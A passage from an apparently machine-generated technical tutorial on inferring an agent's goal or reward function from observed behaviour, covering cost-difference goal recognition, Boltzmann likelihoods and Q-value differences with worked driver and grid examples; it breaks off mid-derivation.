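# Inferring an agent's reward function from plan costs and Q-value differences

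## What is the observer trying to infer, and from what?

Several fields study how to infer an agent's aims from its behaviour. One family of methods starts from a finite list of aims the agent might have. For each aim, an observer compares how well the agent did with how well it could have done, and treats a large shortfall as evidence against that aim. Researchers first measured the shortfall in plan costs, such as minutes of travel. Later work measures it in Q-values, which come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards. The observer and the agent can each be a person or a program. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, give the example of an airport surveillance system that has to judge whether a traveller is heading for a particular boarding gate.

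A driver leaves home in a town with three likely destinations: an airport, a hospital and a railway station. An observer sees the car turn north at the first big junction but doesn't know where it is going. The observer has a map that shows how many minutes it would take to reach each destination from the junction by each road the driver could take first, assuming the driver makes no mistakes afterwards.

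| Destination | North first | East first |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | 10 | 14 |
| Hospital | 9 | 8 |
| Station | 12 | 7 |

North is the fastest way to the airport. Going north adds one minute to a trip to the hospital and five minutes to a trip to the station. If an observer sees someone go north, the airport therefore seems the best guess, the hospital is still quite possible, and the station seems doubtful. We can quantify this judgement with a few definitions.

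### The trip as a decision problem

A state is a description of the agent's situation, which for the driver is the car's location. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as taking the road north. A reward function, R, assigns a number to each step, and the agent wants the total to be large. For the driver, the reward for taking a road is minus the number of minutes it takes, and once the car arrives the reward is zero. The three destinations therefore give three candidate reward functions, which assign the same negative reward to each road and differ only in where those negative rewards stop. Here, a goal is a reward function that rewards reaching one state.

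A Markov decision process combines the states, the actions, a rule for which state follows from which action, the reward function, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, regardless of how the car got there. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models the roads around Pittsburgh this way, with more than 300,000 road segments as states and more than 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions.

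The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 1, the driver's minutes just add up. Discounting matters more when the reward function gives a positive reward for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, as in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022). Without discounting, a driver who takes a detour and arrives late then receives the same reward as one who takes the shorter road. With γ = 0.9 for each one-minute step, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.39 to a driver ten minutes away and 0.25 to a driver fourteen minutes away, so the shorter road is again the better choice.

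A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the total future reward expected from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The state value, V(s), is the largest Q-value available in s. In symbols,

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γV(s′) and V(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a),

where s′ is the state that the action leads to. (If chance plays a part, one averages V(s′) over the possible outcomes.) The table of minutes already contains the driver's Q-values, with γ = 1, once each number has a minus sign in front of it. For the hospital, north has a Q-value of −9 and east has −8, so the junction's state value is −8. The −9 charges the driver for one wrong turn and no more, because the definition supposes perfect driving from then on. Each candidate destination has its own set of Q-values.

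### From scores to probabilities

Bayes' rule combines what the observer believed beforehand with what the observer saw:

P(R | behaviour) = P(behaviour | R) P(R) / Σ P(behaviour | R′) P(R′),

with the sum running over all the candidates R′. P(R) is the prior, the candidate's probability before the observations. P(behaviour | R) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this behaviour from an agent with that reward function. The result on the left is the posterior. As Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2023) note in *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition*, the statement of the problem usually supplies the priors, so the real work lies in estimating the likelihood.

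If drivers never erred, the likelihood would be crude. One lost minute would rule out the hospital altogether. The Boltzmann distribution is more forgiving: it makes the probability of an option proportional to the exponential of its score times a constant, β. An agent that chooses its actions in this way, with Q-values as the scores, follows a Boltzmann policy:

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,a′)),

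with the sum running over the actions a′ available in s. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the standard models of how behaviour depends on reward.

The rationality parameter, β, controls how strongly the agent favors options with higher scores. For example, a driver bound for the hospital might choose between a quicker road scoring −8 and a slower one scoring −9. At β = 0 the scores make no difference, and the driver takes each road half the time. The driver takes the quicker road 52% of the time at β = 0.1, 73% at β = 1, and 95% at β = 3. These percentages depend only on the gap between the scores, so they would be the same for −108 and −109. Setting β high therefore means assuming that the agent rarely chooses an option that scores much lower than the best one.

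The unit of cost matters as well. A β of 1 per minute is the same assumption as a β of 1/60 per second, so readers can't compare the β values in two papers without knowing how each scaled its rewards. The terminology also varies. Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza (2020), in *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition*, call β a temperature, to be tuned to how optimal the agent seems, although in physics the temperature is the inverse of this number. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, divide the Q-values by a parameter λ, which is 1/β, so a small λ means a nearly optimal agent.

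With β = 1, the likelihood of the turn north is 0.98 for a driver going to the airport, 0.27 for the hospital and 0.007 for the station. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives the posteriors in the third row below. The other rows show the posteriors for other values of β.

| β (per minute) | Airport | Hospital | Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| 1 | 78% | 21% | 0.5% |
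| 3 | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% |

The same turn can be weak or nearly conclusive evidence, depending on the value of β the observer chose. Priors can matter just as much. Suppose the observer knows that the driver is a nurse and gives the hospital a prior of 80% and the other two destinations 10% each. At β = 1, the hospital is still more likely than the airport after the turn north, by 69% to 31%. Ziebart and colleagues show something similar on the Pittsburgh map. A car heading west was very unlikely to be going to any of three eastern destinations, and which of the remaining two was more likely depended mainly on the prior.

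The observer multiplies the probabilities of successive actions to get the probability of a longer stretch of driving. Turns that are equally probable under two destinations don't change the odds between them, however many the observer sees.

### Goal recognition and inverse reinforcement learning

The driver's case is an example of goal recognition. In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) define the problem by a set of states, a set of actions, a finite set of candidate goals and a partial sequence of observations. The solution is the goal that makes the observations most likely or, in probabilistic versions, a posterior over all the candidate goals. The observer usually has only one trajectory, and the answer is most useful before that trajectory ends.

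Inverse reinforcement learning generally begins without a short list of candidate reward functions. It estimates a reward function from a policy or, in practice, from many demonstrations of one. For driving, the estimate might be a weight for each type of road and turn, which a program can use to plan trips that no driver in the data made. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies the method to hundreds of millions of states and demonstration trajectories, and reports that this improved route quality by 16–24%.

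The two share most of their methods. Both can use inverse planning, which infers the goal or reward that would have led a planner to act as the agent did. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) seeks a posterior over reward functions with the same Boltzmann model of the agent. The two differ mostly in the range of hypotheses they consider. According to *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), Bayesian inverse planning and plan recognition typically consider only a finite set of goals, or simple symbolic ones.

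The Pittsburgh work combines both problems. Ziebart and colleagues collected over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the costs that the drivers implicitly assigned to different roads and turns. Their model applies the Boltzmann distribution to entire routes, whereas the Boltzmann policy applies it to one turn at a time. They then used Bayes' rule to choose among five destinations for partly driven routes, which is goal recognition with learned costs instead of assumed ones. The same team's companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), dropped the requirement that the possible destinations be fully known in advance. On 1,881 held-out trips, the average distance between the predicted and true destinations fell from 6.7 kilometres with a tenth of the trip observed to 3.3 kilometres with nine tenths observed.

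### From stored plans to computed plans

The traditional approach to goal recognition, which Masters and Sardina describe as still prevalent, uses a plan library rather than a planner. The library stores action sequences, each with the goal it serves. The program finds the stored plan that best matches the observed actions and returns its goal. Masters and Sardina trace the formal version of the problem to work by Kautz and Allen in 1986, which did not allow for uncertainty. Probabilistic methods soon followed.

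However, someone has to write the library. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, note that this is tedious and that the agent may follow a plan the library lacks. For the driver, a complete library would have to include every route to the airport that anyone might take, including those with wrong turns, and a real city has a practically unlimited number of such routes.

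In 2009, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner replaced the library with a model of the domain, which describes the available actions, their effects and their costs. A planner, a program that searches for a low-cost sequence of actions leading to a goal, then generates plans as the observer needs them. Masters and Vered (2021), in *What's the Context?*, credit two other groups with reaching the idea independently at about the same time. Ramírez and Geffner's first version accepted a goal only if the observations fitted an optimal plan for it. Their 2010 version converted the extra cost of the observed actions into a probability, and most cost-based recognition has since built on that version.

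### What the observer assumes

Masters and Vered found 20 assumptions that recur in this literature, many of them unstated. Five of them matter most in the driver's case.

The observer knows the environment, here the roads and the travel times. Masters and Vered had not planned to list this assumption for model-based methods because they thought it obvious, but then they found papers that work with partly known models. Newer methods, which Amado, Shainkopf and colleagues (2024) review in *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition*, learn from data what an expert would otherwise have to write down.

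Amado and colleagues point out that most methods assume the true reward function is one of the candidates. Bayes' rule doesn't check this assumption, so the three posteriors add up to 100% even if the driver is going to the cinema, which isn't one of the candidates.

The agent is roughly rational. Masters and Vered warn that some authors use "rational" to mean that the agent always acts optimally, while others mean only that it is sensitive to costs and sometimes errs. A Boltzmann policy with a moderate β expresses the weaker sense, which is the safer assumption when the agent is a person. Ziebart and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 35% of 2,517 routes taken by 102 drivers were the fastest according to a commercial route planner.

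That figure is also relevant to a fourth assumption, that the agent shares the observer's model of the world, including its costs. If their costs differ, an agent that is optimal by its own costs can look wasteful to the observer. Some of those drivers may have planned well for something other than speed. Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places under six conditions, such as rush hour or fresh snow. No route got more than eight votes under any condition, and 15 of the students changed their choice depending on the conditions.

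Finally, the observer assumes that the agent acts as if unobserved. Researchers call this keyhole recognition, as opposed to intended recognition, where the agent tries to make its aims clear, and deceptive recognition, where it tries to obscure them. People behave differently when they want to be understood. Ho and colleagues had participants move to one of three goals on a grid, either just to get there or to show a partner where the reward was. For each of the two goals where the route could reveal the destination early, participants who were showing a partner chose the more revealing route on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the others. A false assumption here does not always hurt the observer. In the same paper, a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes the demonstrator is only doing the task, learned better from participants who were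 showing a partner than from those who were not.

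## How does the extra cost of a plan become evidence about its goal?

The first version of Ramírez and Geffner's method, from *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009), keeps a goal only if one of its cheapest plans contains the observations. A plan contains the observations if it includes every observed action in the observed order. Other actions can come in between, so the observer need not have seen every action. To test a goal, a program finds the cost of the cheapest plan for that goal and the cost of the cheapest plan for it that contains the observations, and keeps the goal if the two costs are equal.

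In one example, six lettered blocks stand in a single stack, and an agent wants to build a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees the agent take T off A, take R off E and later pick T up from the table. Each word takes at least 14 moves. Only "tray" has a 14-move plan that includes all three observed actions, so the observer rules out the other two words.

The test narrows the list of possible goals quickly when the agent makes no mistakes. Ramírez and Geffner tried it on 778 block problems, each with about 20 candidate words, and the agent always followed an optimal plan. An average of 10.3 words remained when a tenth of the agent's actions were observed, and 2.1 when half were.

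But one wasted step can eliminate every goal. Suppose the driver from the earlier example spends a minute circling the block and then turns north at the junction. The quickest trip to the airport takes 10 minutes, and the quickest trip that includes the loop takes 11, so the airport fails the test. The hospital and the station fail it too, which leaves the observer with no candidates, although the turn north is still good evidence for the airport. Ramírez and Geffner recognised this weakness and suggested at the end of their paper that the difference between the two costs be used as a weight, so that a goal is less probable the larger its difference.

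### From a test to a probability

They carried out this idea a year later in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), but changed one of the two costs. Let c(G,O) be the cost of the cheapest plan for goal G that contains the observations O, and c(G,¬O) the cost of the cheapest plan for G that doesn't contain them. The cost difference is

Δ(G,O) = c(G,O) − c(G,¬O).

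A positive Δ means that an agent pursuing G could have lowered its cost by acting differently, and a negative Δ means that acting differently would have raised it. The subtraction is needed because some goals are farther away than others. For example, the northern road takes 9 minutes from the junction to the hospital and 10 to the airport, yet it is the right route only to the airport.

The Boltzmann distribution turns the two costs into probabilities:

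P(O|G) = α exp(−βc(G,O)) and P(¬O|G) = α exp(−βc(G,¬O)).

The agent's plan either contains the observations or doesn't, so the two probabilities must add up to 1, which determines α. The likelihood is then

P(O|G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ(G,O))).

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. It equals one half when Δ is zero, approaches 1 as Δ becomes more negative, and approaches 0 as Δ grows. Bayes' rule combines the likelihoods with the priors as before.

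In the driver example, not complying with the observed turn north means going east. The cost differences are 10 − 14 = −4 minutes for the airport, 9 − 8 = 1 for the hospital and 12 − 7 = 5 for the station. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.98, 0.27 and 0.007, the same as under the Boltzmann policy. The two models agree here because the driver had only two roads and the observer saw only one choice. They can differ in longer or more complicated cases.

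If the driver circles the block first, the cost differences become 1, 2 and 6 minutes, because the quickest plan that doesn't match the observations is now the quickest trip to each place. With equal priors, the airport gets 69%, the hospital 31% and the station under 1%. This is a sensible answer in a case where the 2009 test gave none. Oddly, though, the loop lowers the airport's share from 78% even though it adds the same minute to every trip.

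Ramírez and Geffner illustrate the method with a "Noisy Walk" on an 11 by 11 grid. An agent starts in the middle of the bottom row and walks to one of six goals, labelled A to F. A horizontal or vertical step costs 1, and a diagonal step costs √2. The agent is going to E, but its path is not part of a shortest route to any goal, so the 2009 test would reject all six.

After step 6, the cheapest plan for A that contains the observed steps costs 7 + 3√2, or about 11.24. The cheapest plan for A that doesn't contain them costs 1 + 5√2, or about 8.07. The difference is 6 − 2√2, about 3.17. For C the difference is only 2(√2 − 1), about 0.83. With β = 1,

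P(O|A) = 1 / (1 + e^3.17) ≈ 0.04 and P(O|C) = 1 / (1 + e^0.83) ≈ 0.30.

Both likelihoods are below one half, so the path would be a little surprising from an agent going to C and very surprising from one going to A. With equal priors, only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, and C is between seven and eight times as probable as A. A, B and C lead until step 3, and C and D lead after step 7. E, the true goal, leads alone only after step 11, but the agent's early detours never rule it out.

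### Why only the cheapest plans count

The derivation above uses an approximation. If an agent prefers lower-cost plans, a natural model gives every plan π for G a probability proportional to exp(−βc(π)). The likelihood of the observations is then a sum over all the plans for G that contain them, which can be an enormous number of plans. Ramírez and Geffner keep only the largest term for the plans that contain the observations and the largest term for the plans that don't. These terms belong to the lowest-cost plan of each kind.

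They give an example of what this loses. Suppose a goal has four plans of equal cost, and only one contains the observations. If the agent is equally likely to follow any of the four, the likelihood of the observations is one quarter. The sigmoid gives one half because it treats the three alternatives as one, comparing only the cost of the best plan with the observations and the best plan without them, which are equal.

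The error can be much larger on a grid, where many routes tie for shortest. Suppose an agent that can't move diagonally takes five steps to the right. One candidate goal is five squares right and five up from the start, and has 252 shortest routes. Another is five right and one up, and has six. For each goal, exactly one shortest route begins with those five steps. Counting shortest routes therefore gives likelihoods of 1/252 and 1/6, which favours the nearer goal by 42 to 1. The sigmoid gives one half for both, so it favours neither.

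An error that is the same for every candidate goal doesn't change the posterior, because Bayes' rule cancels any factor the goals share. The error matters when one goal has many more alternative routes than another. Ramírez and Geffner consider the approximation reasonable if low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and the best plans with and without the observations are unique or differ in cost. City streets and open floors often violate the second condition.

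### How an ordinary planner finds both costs

An ordinary planner has no input for specifying that a plan must include the observed actions or must not include them. The 2010 method encodes these requirements by adding facts to the planning problem.

In the planning language Strips, a situation is a set of facts that are true, and each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and facts that it makes true or false. The method adds one new fact for each observed action, and all the new facts start out false. The first observed action makes its own fact true whenever the agent performs it. Each later observed action makes its fact true only if the fact for the previous observed action is already true. Nothing ever makes these facts false again. The last fact is therefore true at the end of a plan exactly when the plan contains all the observations in order. (If the observer saw the same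 action twice, the second occurrence counts as a separate action with a new name.)

Suppose the observer saw the driver turn north and later cross a bridge. The first added fact means "has turned north", and the second means "has crossed the bridge after turning north". The program uses the planner to find the lowest-cost plan that ends at the airport with the second fact true, which gives c(airport,O), and the lowest-cost plan that ends there with the second fact false, which gives c(airport,¬O). Both are ordinary planning problems, so any standard planner that accepts such goals can solve them, and the observer benefits from any improvement in planners.

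The 2009 paper used a different construction, with duplicate actions and extra goals, which could force a plan to include the observations but not to exclude them. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) still uses this construction, applying it to problems in which goals are tasks that break down into smaller tasks.

A plan counts as not complying with the observations if it misses even one of them. If the observer saw a driver at ten junctions, for example, a route through only nine of them does not comply. Masters and Sardina point out that route-planning programs can easily force a route through given places, but have no built-in way to make it miss at least one of them. In continuous space, the requirement to miss one loses most of its meaning, because a walker can depart from almost any path by an immeasurably small amount, which adds almost nothing to the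 plan's cost.

### Which plan should the observer compare with?

The simpler choice, which the 2009 paper proposed, is to subtract c(G), the lowest cost of any plan for G, from c(G,O). Ramírez and Geffner rejected it in 2010 because it can't separate the goals in some cases. For example, an agent that can move only horizontally or vertically takes its first step up. The three candidate goals, L, M and R, are all above it, but only M is directly above. Each goal has a shortest route that starts with a step up, so c(G,O) − c(G) is zero for all three.

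Starting sideways would not lengthen the path of an agent going to L or R, but it would add two steps for an agent going to M, one to the side and one back. The cost difference is therefore −2 for M and 0 for L and R. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.88 for M and 0.5 for each of the others. With equal priors, the posterior is 47% for M and 27% each for L and R.

E-Martín, R-Moreno and Smith, in *A Fast Goal Recognition Technique based on Interaction Estimates* (2015), work through a similar grid with two goals and get the same two likelihoods. They find the result "somewhat counterintuitive", since the observed step is on an optimal route to both goals. But Bayes' rule supports Ramírez and Geffner, because an observation that one goal requires and another only allows should favour the goal that requires it. The simpler score can't reflect this, because it is never negative and so never gives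 a likelihood above one half.

Masters and Sardina prove that the two scores differ only when every optimal plan for the goal contains the observations. If some optimal plan doesn't contain them, it is also a lowest-cost plan among those that don't, so c(G,¬O) = c(G) and the scores are equal. Otherwise, any plan that doesn't contain them must cost more than c(G), and the scores differ.

The driver's turn north is an example of that one case, because every quickest route to the airport goes north. The simpler score lowers the airport's likelihood from 0.98 to 0.5 and doesn't change the others. With equal priors, the airport's posterior falls from 78% to 64%, and the hospital's rises from 21% to 35%. The destinations stay in the same order. Masters and Sardina prove that this holds whenever the observed behaviour is the only optimal way to reach one goal and is suboptimal for all the others.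 The order can change only if the behaviour is also optimal for another goal, as in the example with L, M and R.

With the simpler score, a program can compute the cheapest cost to each goal once and reuse it after every new observation, because that cost doesn't depend on what the agent does. The simpler score also avoids a special case that a program using Δ has to handle. If every possible plan contains the observations, c(G,¬O) is infinite and Δ is minus infinity.

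E-Martín and colleagues tested both scores with an optimal planner and no time limit. In the block-stacking, campus, intrusion and logistics problems, both scores put the true goal first, alone or tied, equally often. In the kitchen problems, the simpler score did so more often, 100% of the time against 86%, when the observer saw half of the actions or fewer. But it also left slightly more goals tied for first place, which makes it easier to include the right one. With all actions observed, the simpler score took 558 seconds per block-stacking problem instead of 705, and 481 seconds per kitchen problem instead of 694.

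The simpler score is usually good enough for an observer who only wants to know which goal is most likely, and *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) also compares behaviour with the lowest-cost plan overall. An observer who needs the probabilities themselves has more reason to use the more complex 2010 version.

### Results in six domains

Ramírez and Geffner tested the 2010 method in six domains. In Block Words, the agent stacks letters to spell one of 20 words. In Easy Grid, it carries keys through a grid with locked squares. In Logistics, it moves packages by truck and plane, and in Intrusion Detection, it is a hacker attacking servers. In Campus, the observer infers a student's activity from changes of location. In Kitchen, the agent makes breakfast, lunch or dinner, and the observer sees only which objects it takes and which appliances it uses.

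For each problem, they picked a hidden goal and a plan for it, and gave the method between 10% and 100% of the plan's actions. The hidden plans were suboptimal in Campus and Kitchen and optimal in the other four domains. All actions cost 1, all goals had equal priors, and each result is an average over 15 problems. They compared an optimal planner with LAMA, a faster planner that doesn't guarantee the lowest-cost plan. They ran LAMA in a greedy mode, which stops at the first plan it finds, and in an anytime mode, which keeps looking for better plans until time runs out.

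In the table below, a hit means the hidden goal was among the goals with the highest probability. "Top goals" is the average number of goals that tied for the highest probability, and times are in seconds per recognition problem.

| Domain (goals) | Actions seen | Optimal: hits | Top goals | Time | Greedy: hits | Top goals | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Words (20) | 10% | 100% | 6.0 | 1,184 | 0% | 1.7 | 53 |
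| | 50% | 100% | 2.2 | 1,423 | 54% | 1.2 | 53 |
| Easy Grid (7.5 on average) | 10% | 75% | 1.4 | 73 | 75% | 1.4 | 4 |
| | 50% | 100% | 1.0 | 203 | 100% | 1.0 | 9 |
| Intrusion Detection (15) | 10% | 100% | 1.8 | 26 | 100% | 2.2 | 4 |
| | 50% | 100% | 1.0 | 104 | 100% | 1.0 | 4 |
| Logistics (10) | 10% | 90% | 2.3 | 121 | 60% | 1.8 | 4 |
| | 50% | 100% | 1.2 | 813 | 100% | 1.2 | 5 |
| Campus (2) | 10% | 93% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 67% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
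| | 50% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 80% | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Kitchen (3) | 10% | 88% | 1.3 | 78 | 88% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| | 50% | 100% | 1.3 | 219 | 100% | 1.3 | 0.7 |

With the optimal planner, the method ranked the hidden goal first, alone or tied, in every problem where it was given at least half of the actions. The hit rates with 10% of the actions are almost as high, partly because ties count as hits. In Block Words, a tenth of a ten-step plan is one action, and an average of six words tied for first place after it, so an observer who had to name one word would usually have been wrong.

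When there is little evidence, the method can miss the hidden goal even if its inference is sound. If every optimal plan for another goal includes the observed action, but some optimal plans for the hidden goal avoid it, the method ranks the other goal higher. Ramírez and Geffner call this entirely reasonable, and the same reasoning favours M over L and R.

The greedy planner's plans can be longer than necessary, and by different amounts for the two costs. If it overestimates c(G,O) by two steps and gets c(G,¬O) right, Δ is too large by 2, which at β = 1 divides the odds of the observations under that goal by more than seven. In Block Words, the greedy planner's hit rate reached only 73% even when every action was observed. Anytime LAMA did much better with a limit of 240 seconds per problem. It equalled the optimal planner's hit rate everywhere except in Block Words with 10% of the actions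 observed, where it scored 75%.

The method's accuracy also depends on the choice of test problems. E-Martín and colleagues drew new goals at random and reran it with the same optimal planner. In Logistics with half of the actions observed, the hit rate was 66%, compared with 100% in the original test, and an average of 2.3 goals tied for first place, compared with 1.2.

Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, identify a more general weakness. The plans in the standard test sets, which descend from Ramírez and Geffner's, all come from similar planners, and the tests don't measure whether a method recognises the same goal when the agent reaches it in different ways. The researchers generated five plans for each goal and tried a method based on landmarks, actions that every plan for a goal must include.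 With half of the actions observed, its precision was 90% if recognising the goal from one of the five plans was enough, and 54% if it had to recognise the goal from all five. A high score on one plan per goal is therefore weak evidence about how a method performs on other plans for the same goal. The researchers didn't test the cost difference itself, which might do better or worse.

### How hard are the costs to compute?

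The 2010 method solves two planning problems for every candidate goal, so each Block Words problem, with its 20 candidate goals, required solving 40 planning problems. According to E-Martín and colleagues, even fairly simple logistics and block-stacking problems can take 15 to 30 minutes, which is too slow for a robot that has to react to the person next to it.

Faster computers won't fully solve this. In *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024) prove that, with the simpler score, finding the goals with the smallest cost difference is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these, and every known algorithm for them takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof works because finding the cheapest plan for a goal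 is already this hard, and requiring the plan to contain the observations makes it no harder. Ramírez and Geffner's construction turns that requirement into another ordinary planning problem.

The difficulty comes from how compactly planning problems describe the world. Twenty facts that can each be true or false give about a million possible situations, and each additional fact doubles the number. Standard shortest-path algorithms are fast on a road map because the map lists its junctions one by one.

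Masters and Sardina found a further shortcut for maps. The cost of the path the agent has already travelled is the same for every destination, so it cancels when the observer compares them. To rank the destinations, the observer needs only the cost from the agent's current location to each one minus the cost from its starting point to that destination. This gives the same ranking as the simpler score without any record of the route. A program can also compute the ranking for every location in advance.

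In the airport example, this makes it possible to draw a boundary around a gate. If the priors are equal, that gate is always the most probable destination for a traveller inside the boundary. Suppose the gate is 10 minutes from the entrance, the only other gate is 8 minutes from the entrance, and the two gates are 6 minutes apart. The boundary is then (6 + 10 − 8)/2 = 4 minutes from the first gate. Security staff could wait there instead of following travellers around the terminal. However, this method ignores the route, so the gates get the same ranking whether a traveller walked straight to a spot or wandered past every other gate on the way.

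Where no map is available, researchers estimate the costs. E-Martín and colleagues use a plan graph, which records roughly how soon, and at what cost, each fact can become true. Outside the grid domain this took less than two seconds per problem, but accuracy fell when few actions were observed. In block stacking, the hit rate dropped from 100% with all actions observed to 13% with 30% of them. Meneguzzi and colleagues use linear programming to count how often each action must occur, ignoring the order of the actions. This gives a lower bound on the true cost. The difference between two lower bounds can still be too high or too low, so the ranking of the goals remains an estimate.

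Both of these methods use planning techniques for goal recognition. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) instead applies goal recognition to planning. A planner builds many partial plans and must repeatedly choose which one to extend. The paper's planner treats each partial plan as if it were an agent's observed behaviour, estimates how strongly it suggests that the agent is pursuing the goal, and extends the most suggestive plans first.

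One planning program does not use the cost difference to score partial plans, because that would require the same cost estimates that planners already rely on. It instead samples 100 simplified plans, in which no action makes a fact false, and estimates how often each fact becomes true on the way to the goal. A partial plan scores well if the facts it has made true are common in those samples. With this score as a tie-breaker, an existing planner solved 1,560 of 1,831 benchmark problems within 30 minutes each, up from 1,510 without it. A stronger version solved 1,655, against 1,641 for the best existing planner in the comparison. However, the basic version's plans were often longer. The original planner found the lower-cost plan in about 761 problems, and the basic version did in about 370.

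## How do Q-values take the place of plan costs?

A planner computes the cost of one plan at a time, for one goal and one starting point. Q-values cover every first action in every state, and with rewards like the driver's, they are plan costs with a minus sign. In *Search on the Replay Buffer*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019) use this link to get costs from Q-values. Their program learns Q-values with a reward of −1 for every step and uses them to estimate the lengths of shortest paths.

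Q-values are also defined when a plan has no definite cost. If a road may be blocked, for example, the cost of a fixed list of turns is uncertain, but each turn still has an expected reward. A program can also learn Q-values by trial and error, without being given a model of the domain.

Ramírez and Geffner used Q-values to infer goals as early as 2011, in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent is unsure of the state. In their example, an agent wants item A, item B or both, and each item is in one of three drawers. A has a 60% chance of being in drawer 1 and a 40% chance of being in drawer 2. B is most likely in drawer 2 and has a 10% chance of being in drawer 1. When the agent looks in the right drawer, it overlooks the item one time in five.

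An observer sees the agent open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. The prior probabilities of the agent's possible goals are 40% for A, 40% for B and 20% for both, and the posteriors are 53%, 31% and 16%. Returning to drawer 1 would be wasteful without uncertainty, but it makes sense if the agent may have missed A the first time. Ramírez and Geffner assume a Boltzmann policy, with Q-values that depend on what the agent believes about the drawers. Because the observer may miss some actions, their program simulates many agents for each goal and counts how many perform the observed actions in the observed order.

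### The Q-difference

If the observer sees every step, a much shorter calculation is possible. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, use it to model an observer who suspects nothing. For each candidate reward function R and observed steps o, they compute

Δ_R(o) = Σ [Q_R(s,a) − maxₐ′ Q_R(s,a′)],

with the sum running over the observed pairs of state and action. Each term is the Q-value of the action the agent took minus the state value, V(s). The term is zero if the agent did the best thing available for R, and negative otherwise. Researchers in reinforcement learning call Q(s,a) − V(s) the advantage of an action.

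A Boltzmann distribution turns these Q-differences into probabilities. With equal priors and a rationality parameter β,

P(R | o) = exp(βΔ_R(o)) / Σ exp(βΔ_R′(o)),

where the sum runs over all the candidates R′. (The published version has no β and handles the prior differently, as explained below.)

The driver who turns north has Q-differences of 0 for the airport, −1 for the hospital and −5 for the station. At β = 1, the posteriors are 73%, 27% and 0.5%. The Boltzmann policy gave 78%, 21% and 0.5% for the same turn, because it also accounts for how good the driver's other options were.

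The observer needs one set of Q-values for each candidate and can compute them all before the agent moves. Each new observation then takes one subtraction per candidate. Liu and colleagues computed the Q-values for their grid maps by value iteration, which starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly recalculates each one from its neighbours until they stop changing. For Pac-Man, they used Q-learning, which estimates the values from experience of playing the game.

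### A worked example

An agent starts at (0,0) on an open grid and can move up, down, left or right at a cost of 1. Its goal is A at (3,3), B at (−3,3) or C at (0,5), and the observer sees it go up, up and right. The table shows Q(s,a) minus V(s) for each move.

| Move | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up from (0,0) | −6 − (−6) = 0 | −6 − (−6) = 0 | −5 − (−5) = 0 |
| Up from (0,1) | −5 − (−5) = 0 | −5 − (−5) = 0 | −4 − (−4) = 0 |
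| Right from (0,2) | −4 − (−4) = 0 | −6 − (−4) = −2 | −5 − (−3) = −2 |
| Q-difference | 0 | −2 | −2 |

At (0,2), the agent is four moves from B. Going right takes one move and leaves it five moves away, so the Q-value of going right is −6. This is two lower than the best available Q-value, because the agent will have to undo the step. The same is true for C.

With β = 1, the exponentials are 1 for A and e^−2 ≈ 0.135 for each of the others. They add up to about 1.271, so the posteriors are 0.787 for A and 0.107 each for B and C. With β = 0.1, the exponentials are 1, 0.819 and 0.819, and the posteriors are 0.379, 0.310 and 0.310, so an observer with the lower β learns hardly anything from the move to the right.

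The first two moves leave all three goals tied, although C should be ahead. Going straight up is the only shortest route to C, whereas only four of A's 20 shortest routes begin with two moves up. An agent going to C was therefore more likely to start this way. The Q-difference doesn't capture this because it can't rise above zero, however strongly an action points to one goal.

### Why the sum is a cost difference

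The Q-difference looks at one action at a time, while the cost difference compares whole plans. When moves have certain effects and there is no discounting, they measure the same thing. Let the agent pass through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and collect rewards r₀, r₁, …, r_{T−1}. The Q-value of each action is then the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, so each term of the sum is

Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

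V(s₁) appears with a plus sign in the term for the first move and a minus sign in the term for the second, so it cancels. So does every other value between the start and the end. This leaves

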